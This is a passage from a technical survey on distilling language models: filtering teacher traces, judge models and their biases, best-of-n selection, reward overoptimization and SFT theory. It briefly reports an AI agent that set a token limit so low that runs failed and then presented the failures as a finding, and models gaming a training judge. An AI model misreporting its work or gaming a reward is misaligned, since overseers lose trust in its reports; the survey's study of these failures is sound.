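| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | General reasoning | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Reasoner | Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | – | 53.5 | 50.3 | 50.0 |

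Averaged over all of Yu and colleagues' math results, students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on right ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. The Qwen3-4B student's accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, so it had not simply memorized the wrong answers.

Many of the wrong solutions were nearly right. One published example handles a long product of fractions correctly, except that it starts from the second term instead of the first, and it gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student can learn the method from such a solution almost as well as from a correct one. The results are much weaker evidence about solutions that make no sense. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), which also got better students without a correctness filter, cites earlier work in which shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than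 wrong final answers.

The large advantage for wrong solutions in Tian and colleagues' general reasoning results calls for more caution. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 71% of the wrong math solutions in the category "evaluation system", compared with 5% under logic and less than 1% under calculation. The name suggests a problem with how the answers were scored. If so, many of the "wrong" math solutions may have been sound.

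Correctness mattered more when Tian and colleagues trained models on MMLU questions, many of which depend on facts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that exam, the four Qwen students scored 4 to 10 points higher when trained on right answers than on wrong ones, while Llama scored less than a point higher.

Filtering also helped in *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026), a study of models that generate images from text. With identical prompts, training only on images that passed a check added 5.7 points on the main test. The gain was 8.0 points for the number of objects, where the teacher scored 80.5, and 3.4 points for their positions, where it scored 90.3. The check may have helped more here than in math because a wrong image, such as one with four cats instead of three, has no reasoning steps that could still be useful.

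A developer who wants to teach a base model to reason at length can probably keep most traces that reach wrong answers. Checking is more valuable when the student is meant to learn the answers themselves.

The developer can also repair a wrong trace. In an example from *Recursive Offline Distillation*, a student is asked for the perimeter of a 3-by-2 rectangle, multiplies the sides and gets 6. One repair replaces the trace with a new explanation of the correct answer, 10. This resembles the method that did so much harm in Lee and colleagues' math experiments. Another repair keeps the trace and adds a correction, which explains that 6 is the area and then adds up the four sides.

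### Choosing prompts before paying for full traces

All of these filters work on finished answers, so the developer pays for every trace that the filter later removes. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose SFTProbe, a method that selects prompts after reading only the start of each trace:

1. The teacher writes the first 100 tokens of its reasoning for every prompt.
2. A slightly altered copy of the student processes these tokens. The method splits the prompts from each source into two groups by loss (the average surprisal of the tokens) and drops the group with the lower loss as too easy.
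3. The teacher continues the remaining traces to 1,000 tokens. Several altered copies of the student process them, which gives each trace a short list of losses.
4. The method groups traces with similar lists and picks the same number from each group, so that the selection is varied.
5. The teacher finishes only the selected traces.

The alterations are necessary because the original student's loss on the opening tokens is a poor indicator of difficulty. As the researchers move the student's parameters away from their trained values, the loss rises faster on hard problems than on easy ones. The two kinds of problem are easiest to tell apart at the inflection point, where the loss curve stops bending upward. The researchers choose directions for the alterations in step 3 by briefly training a small add-on to the student with 800 examples.

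For math, Jin and colleagues started from 192,000 questions and had QwQ-32B write the selected traces. A student trained on 5,000 of them matched OpenThinker-7B, which the OpenThoughts team had trained on 89,000 math examples from an earlier dataset. Preparing the data was 53 times faster. With 7,500 examples, the student did 2.5 points better. The published procedure includes no check of the final answers.

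The comparison with 89,000 examples doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in the larger dataset, and QwQ was the better teacher in the later OpenThoughts experiments. A comparison in medicine is fairer because every method chose 1,000 examples from the same finished traces. SFTProbe beat the best alternative by 1.1 points with a Llama student and roughly tied with it with a Qwen student, and it took much less time.

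## Scoring answers with a judge model

Filters for correctness need something to check answers against, such as a known result or unit tests. A request for a wedding speech or for advice about a difficult colleague has neither, so developers usually have a language model judge the answers.

### Setting up the judge

The simplest judge reads one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. Many answers then tie at 4. Developers can get a finer score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", the answer scores 4.4.

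In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids the need for a consistent scale, but comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 comparisons, while scoring them one at a time takes sixteen. Lambert writes that early prompts ended with "The answer is:", and developers checked whether "A" or "B" had the higher probability as the next token. He says current judges write out their reasoning before they choose.

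A reference answer helps when the judge can't reliably solve the task itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with an ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Those questions would be easy for current models, but the same problem arises with any task too hard for the judge.

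Many prompts have no single right answer to use as a reference, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. One of Lambert's examples asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its rubric has hard rules, such as "exactly five distinct artifacts", and softer principles, such as engaging language. For each criterion $i$, the judge decides whether the answer meets it ($v_i=1$) or not ($v_i=0$). Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, combine the verdicts using a weight $w_i$ for each criterion:

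$$s=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and last scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Another model usually writes the rubrics. It is typically prompted to produce 7 to 20 items, with weights of up to 5 for essential facts and negative weights for common mistakes. A good rubric contains much of what a good answer needs. When Rezaei and colleagues put the rubric in the answering model's prompt, scores on medical and science questions rose by 31 to 46 points.

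An average over many criteria can hide a fatal flaw. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on real tasks from their research group, Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A developer can avoid keeping such answers by rejecting any that fail an essential item and using the weighted score only to rank the rest.

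### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues built the best-known early dataset of model judgments, *UltraFeedback*, in 2023. They collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models answer each one, drawn from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then read the four answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and wrote a reason for each rating. The aspects were instruction following, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. The dataset contains about 256,000 answers and roughly a million ratings. Lambert credits it with starting the wide use of DPO.

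The answers came from many models, so the judge could compare answers of clearly different quality. Because each aspect is rated separately, an answer that sounds helpful but contains invented facts can receive a 5 for helpfulness and a 1 for truthfulness. A developer who trains on the average score loses this distinction.

Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, later sorted the answers by overall score and read the ones at the top. They found hundreds with a score of 10 out of 10 next to a harsh written critique, which revealed an error in the scores. Other developers had already trained models on those scores. Reading a few dozen of the highest-rated answers takes an hour or two and can catch errors that average scores would not reveal.

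### Prompted judges and reward models

UltraFeedback's judge was a general language model prompted with grading instructions. Developers can change such a judge's criteria by editing the prompt, and they can read its reasons. But it is slow, and the number of calls grows quickly when it grades answers during RL. In their RL runs, Rezaei and colleagues graded sixteen answers per prompt over five passes through 12,519 medical prompts, which took about a million calls.

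A reward model is faster because it processes an answer once and outputs a number, without writing anything. Its criteria come from its training data, so changing them means training it again. The usual training data are pairs in which $y_w$ is the better answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the worse one, and the loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

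If the better answer scores 2 points higher, $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better.

Developers often have a prompted judge label the pairs, then train a reward model on its labels. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, measured how much of the judge's ability the reward model acquires. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks. One, RM-Bench, separates quality from style by pairing right and wrong answers that differ in length and formatting. A grader that guesses would score 50 in every column.

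| Grader | RewardBench average | RM-Bench, right answer more elaborate | RM-Bench, same style | RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as prompted judge | 82.4 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| Reward model from the full RM-Distiller method | 79.5 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |

The ordinary reward model beat its teacher only when the right answer was also the more elaborate one. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, it chose the wrong answer 86% of the time. It had mostly learned to favor long, heavily formatted text, a bias that was much weaker in its teacher.

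Zhou and colleagues attribute the reward model's low score to its training pairs. The two answers in a pair came from different models, so they differed in length and layout as well as quality, and the reward model could get most of the labels right from the layout. Their method has the teacher correct the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. In their example, the rejected answer says that `L[0]` gives the last element of a Python list, and the corrected one is identical except for `L[-1]`. The score improved from 13.6 to 32.2, which is still worse than guessing. The improvement is not due to the edited pairs alone, because the method also trains on the size of the quality difference and on the teacher's own text.

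Developers can also train the judge itself, usually by RL with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a human label and 0 otherwise. This works well for math and code, where the judge needs to apply an obvious criterion carefully, but less well for chat, where the judge must first decide which criteria matter. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used the short reasons that human annotators wrote beside their labels, such as "difficult to read". They gave a copy of the judge the reason in its prompt, and trained the judge to match that copy's token probabilities without seeing the reason. These judges beat the RL-trained ones by 2 to 9 points on subjective categories and were about as good on objective ones.

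According to Lambert, dedicated judge models such as Prometheus rarely appear in published recipes. Leading general models have already had a lot of training in judging, so a specialized judge is mainly worthwhile for a developer with private data.

### Order and length

A pairwise judge may favor whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues sampled two similar answers to each question from the same model and had GPT-4 compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. Newer judges still have the problem. In *TASTE*, a 2026 test of judgment about research proposals, reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

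The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and average the results. If a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%. This cancels out the preference for first place but takes twice as many judge calls. Averaging doesn't fix an unreliable judge, however. In *TASTE*, the models whose verdicts changed most with the order were also less accurate even after averaging. A stricter rule is to drop every pair on which the two verdicts differ, which would have removed 35% of Zheng and colleagues' pairs.

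Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues isolated the bias by adding reworded copies of list items to answers that contained lists, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Training with a stronger judge can still make a model's answers longer. When Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by RL with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answers became much longer. A method without a judge reached similar scores, and its best score on the 7B model came with answers about half as long.

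*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects a judge's verdicts for answer length. It fits a model that predicts the verdict from the identity of the two systems, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length, then calculates what the verdict would have been if both answers had been equally long. Before this correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected rankings also correlated better with human votes (0.98 instead of 0.94). A developer can adjust scores in the same way when choosing training answers, though this will also penalize some answers that needed the extra detail.

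### Judges that favor their own text

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested judge models for self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people, then converted the scores to a common scale. If a judge gives its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2, its preference for Claude 2's summary is 2/(2+3), or 0.4, and any value below 0.5 means the judge scored its own summary higher.

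GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the weaker models to recognize their own text better, and self-preference rose in proportion to recognition. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, although fine-tuning could have changed both for some other reason.

In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more capable models were no less biased toward their own work than less capable ones, and some were more biased.

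A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to earlier studies, which lacked direct experimental manipulation. The objection applies less to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), in which Kelly Hong of Epoch AI found that the models tested preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standards.

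A company's name alone seems to have little effect on a judge's ratings. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents, Claude and Codex, rated 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Claude rated code labeled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally, Codex favored its own label only slightly, and both gave the highest ratings to code labeled as human. Removing names from the answers is thus unlikely to reduce self-preference much. If the bias comes from the style or content of the text, the developer needs a different judge.

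A judge model can be biased toward a student's answers, even if it wrote none of them, when it is related to the teacher that wrote the student's training data, because the student then writes somewhat like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. The judge and teacher may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

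To measure how much judge models favor students trained on their own answers, Li and colleagues trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. They compared each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under two judges. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model judges averages 50%, so its win rate under its teacher is inflated by 20% relative to that average. The inflation was over 20% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini and close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. It was also smaller when the judge and teacher were different models from the same family than when they were the same model. The judges were poor at recognizing text from their own students, so a test for self-recognition would miss this bias.

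When the same model serves as teacher, filter and final judge, a student's large gains can come partly from learning that model's preferences. Grading the student with programs, as the A3-Synth developers did, keeps the judge's preferences out of the final score.

### Picking the best of many

Judging errors that look harmless in a single verdict matter more when a developer keeps only the top-scoring answer. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of sixteen scores lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 2, so the winning score is $1.77\times\sqrt2\approx2.50$ above the mean. On average, half of that comes from noise, so the real gain in quality is 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge.

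In general, the gain in quality is

$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and of the judge's error.

| Answers per prompt | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with equal noise | Gain according to the noisy judge | Largest KL divergence from the teacher |
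|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3.31 | 3.17 |

The gain measured by the noisy judge is always twice the real gain. A developer who wants to know how much selection has helped needs scores from people or from a judge that wasn't used for the selection.

The last column gives the most that picking the best of $n$ answers can change the distribution of the teacher's outputs:

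$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best of }n\,\|\,\text{teacher})\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, suppose an answer scores higher than a share $u$ of the teacher's answers. Selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower and any of the $n$ draws could be the one selected. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the right-hand side, which is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise. It grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so selecting from 256 answers per prompt gives a divergence of at most 4.55, while RL against the same judge has no such built-in limit.

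If the judge's errors are purely random, sampling more answers always helps, though slowly. Real judges also make systematic errors, and these affect the choice more often as the number of answers grows. If one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the judge score it above every answer without the flaw, the top-scoring answer will be flawed for about 15% of prompts with 16 answers, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

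Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and selected answers with the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the score used for selection goes on rising. RL shows a similar pattern. Rezaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained models against one rubric judge and had a panel of judges from other families check the results. As training went on, the models found more answers that pleased the training judge but not the panel.

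Asking the same judge several times reduces only random error. Averaging four independent verdicts cuts the noise variance to a quarter and, in the example with sixteen answers, raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias toward long answers, because that bias affects all four verdicts equally.

Judges from different families are more likely to make different mistakes. Using two equally noisy judges would raise the gain to 1.44 if their errors were unrelated, but only to 1.28 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues found that a panel of three smaller models from separate families agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, and cost less than a seventh as much. Companies now train on much of the same data and often on each other's outputs, so current models' errors may be less independent.

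### Judging research proposals

Model judges do well on ordinary chat. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, while people agreed with each other on 81%. Judgments that depend on expertise are much harder to get right.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

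The human labels needed a lot of filtering. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of others 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human accuracy of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

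Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose correctly 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this was only narrowly better than guessing, and the other models were all within the range of chance. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

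The models scored low partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. This happened especially when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. Example judgments didn't reliably help. Several models used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

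A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The result may therefore reflect how well each group judges quickly more than how well it could judge with effort, though most data pipelines use quick judgments.

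Models do far better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code and returned the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37). A judge that can run an experiment or look up a source probably deserves more trust than one that only reads, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

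### When to use human labels

A developer can also let the judge abstain when it is unsure, then discard those pairs or send them to people. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi used a small set of human labels to find how confident a judge must be before its verdicts reach a chosen level of agreement with people. On a set of chat comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, their method guaranteed that level while deciding almost 80% of the cases, partly by using smaller models for the easy ones. The threshold is reliable only for prompts like those in the human-labeled set, and a judge that is confidently wrong about a whole topic will not abstain on it.

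Early research on AI feedback concluded that it could replace human labels entirely, particularly for chat. Lambert reports that later studies covering more kinds of tasks found it best to have models label most pairs and people label the hard ones. No study has yet found the right balance across all domains. The *TASTE* labels also show that sending hard cases to a single expert isn't enough, because before filtering, two experienced researchers who disagreed with a model would often have disagreed with each other.

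## Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Once the filters and judges have done their work, the developer trains the student on the remaining answers, usually with SFT.

### From sequence-level distillation to the SFT loss

Kim and Rush started from a loss over whole answers. If the teacher writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $q(y\mid x)$, and the student would write it with probability $p(y\mid x)$, the loss is

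$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{y} q(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can calculate this sum over every possible answer directly, but it is also the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over answers drawn from the teacher. A developer can therefore estimate it from $N$ sampled answers:

$$\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y^{(i)}\mid x)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p\big(y^{(i)}_t\mid x,\,y^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

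The second form, which splits each answer into its tokens, is the SFT loss. Kim and Rush mention this sampling version but didn't use it in their experiments.

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, shows what the loss achieves by adding and subtracting the teacher's own log-probabilities:

$$-\sum_y q\log p=-\sum_y q\log q+\sum_y q\log\frac{q}{p}=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

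The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher, so the student can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence from teacher to student, called the forward KL. With a finite dataset, this holds on average, and a student that sees the same few answers many times may memorize them instead of learning the teacher's distribution.

The direction of the divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher alternates between two good answers, and the student can end up in one of two states:

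| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Second good answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Bad answer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.22 | 1.62 |

SFT favors student A, which gives a bad answer a fifth of the time, over student B, which almost never does. This is because SFT minimizes the forward KL, which is large whenever the student gives very low probability to something the teacher writes. A student with limited capacity therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

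### What sampling and filtering change

Sampled text contains less information than the teacher's full probabilities. If the teacher assigns 0.6 to "big", 0.3 to "large" and 0.1 to "huge", a student trained to match probabilities gets all three numbers at once. A student trained on text gets only one of the words, and it needs many similar examples to learn the proportions.

In Kim and Rush's English-German experiments, training on the teacher's translations worked better than matching its word probabilities. A student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after ordinary training. It scored 15.4 when it also matched the teacher's word probabilities and 18.9 when it trained on the teacher's translations. The comparison is confounded because the student that matched probabilities did so on human translations rather than the teacher's. Kim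 and Rush suggest that the student trained on the teacher's translations gained by modeling only the teacher's most likely outputs. On average, it assigned 16.9% of its probability to its top translation, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training.

That student copied a narrower distribution than its teacher's, and the same happens in most pipelines. SFT copies whatever distribution the dataset has, so a low temperature, top-p sampling and every filter change the target. If a share $Z$ of the teacher's answers to a prompt pass a filter, the new target is

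$$q_{\text{pass}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}q(y\mid x)/Z & \text{if } y \text{ passes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, a teacher might give a short correct answer 50% of the time, a long correct one 25% and a wrong one 25%. After filtering, the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%, so short correct answers are still twice as common as long ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that filtering makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that removes every failing answer. The divergence from the original distribution is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the share of answers that pass. It is 0.29 here and 2.30 for a prompt where a tenth of the answers pass.

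### Practical choices

Developers usually calculate the loss on the answer tokens only. The student still receives the prompt as input, but it isn't trained to write prompts. Developers must also decide how to average the loss. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives an 8,000-token reasoning trace 40 times the weight of a 200-token answer, while averaging within each answer first gives them equal weight.

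In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained on ChatGPT's outputs for one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. According to the online report *DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek trained its distilled models for two or three epochs, with 64 examples per step and up to 32,768 tokens per example.

Packing puts several short examples into one sequence so that the processors don't waste time on empty positions. Examples of 1,500, 300 and 200 tokens fit into one block of 2,048 tokens and leave 48 positions empty. In three separate blocks, they would leave 4,144 empty. The training program should prevent the model from attending to one example while it processes another. Blocks must also be long enough for the data, because a block shorter than the trace cuts off the final answer.

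Full fine-tuning changes all of the student's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each large matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small learned correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but it protects the student's earlier knowledge less than one might expect.

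Developers also mix different kinds of data, usually to keep a student that trains on one skill from losing others.

### Exposure bias

During SFT, the student predicts each token from a prefix that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, the prefix no longer resembles the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

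Small error rates add up even if one mistake doesn't lead to another. If the student has a 0.1% chance of an error at each token, the share of 1,000-token answers without any error is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37.$$

For 8,000 tokens, it is about 0.03%. Students do solve problems with traces that long, so many of their errors must be harmless or get corrected.

Imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions, offers a bound on how far mistakes can compound. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), for instance, programs learned to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. Suppose the learner departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert would reach. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits Ross and Bagnell with showing that over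 $L$ steps the learner then loses at most about

$$\min\{L,\ \epsilon L^2\}.$$

The square in the bound $\epsilon L^2$ comes from assuming that the learner never recovers from a mistake. It makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$ and may then get all $L-t$ remaining steps wrong. Summing $\epsilon(L-t)$ over all steps gives about $\epsilon L^2/2$, which is within the bound. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound allows 10 bad steps out of 100. At 1,000 steps it allows all 1,000 to be bad, so it no longer limits the number of mistakes.

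The bound is a worst case, and it fits language models only loosely. Lambert calls the comparison an analogy, because the bound counts every departure from the expert as an error, whereas a student that writes "large" instead of "big" has usually done no harm. The SFT loss also has a better guarantee of its own. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, training on $n$ demonstrations with this loss gives

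$$D_H^2(\text{student},\text{expert})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length $L$ does not appear. However, a teacher that samples its tokens doesn't always act the same way, and the proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which a small student may be unable to do.

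Reasoning traces may reduce the problem because they show the teacher recovering from mistakes. In one of DeepSeek's examples, the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait", and starts checking its earlier steps. A student can learn from such passages how to backtrack, but the mistakes in them are the teacher's, so the student has to train on text it wrote itself to practice correcting its own.

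### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

SFT on teacher text became the standard way to give smaller models reasoning ability in January 2025, when DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. For some 600,000 of them, an intermediate version of R1 answered each reasoning prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

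DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models on this data without any RL. The scores are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model (January 2025) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
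| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B with RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 7B student beat GPT-4o on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond, where they scored about the same. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who was most surprised that 800,000 good samples were enough to turn other models into reasoning models.

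DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same 32B Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. The training budgets were not equal, since the distilled model benefited from all the RL used to train R1. DeepSeek also found that RL after distillation brought significant further gains, and suggested that surpassing the best existing models may still require larger base models and more RL.

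### Style without ability

Two years earlier, the evidence had pointed the other way. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training made the students worse:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
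|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The students had learned its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. In one example, the student explained a machine learning method in the same confident layout as ChatGPT but got all of it wrong. Raters who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. Training on more conversations did little to improve benchmark scores, but using a larger base model improved them.

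The math scores of R1's students show that SFT can transfer more than style, because math tests check only the final answer. This is consistent with the 2023 results, since targeted data already worked then and DeepSeek's data was targeted at math, code and science. Its students were also stronger base models, some of them built for math. The experiments with wrong solutions suggested that reasoning traces mainly teach students how to work through a problem with knowledge they already have. The 2023 objection still applies to facts that the student never learned.

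### Teaching facts the student doesn't know

A large teacher's answers contain many facts that a small student hasn't learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model trains on such facts. They first asked a PaLM 2 base model a question about each fact many times and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly. They then trained copies of the model on facts from one group at a time and tested them on other questions. With early stopping, training ends when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which here took 5 to 10 epochs.

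| How often the base model knew the training facts | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Only in some random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

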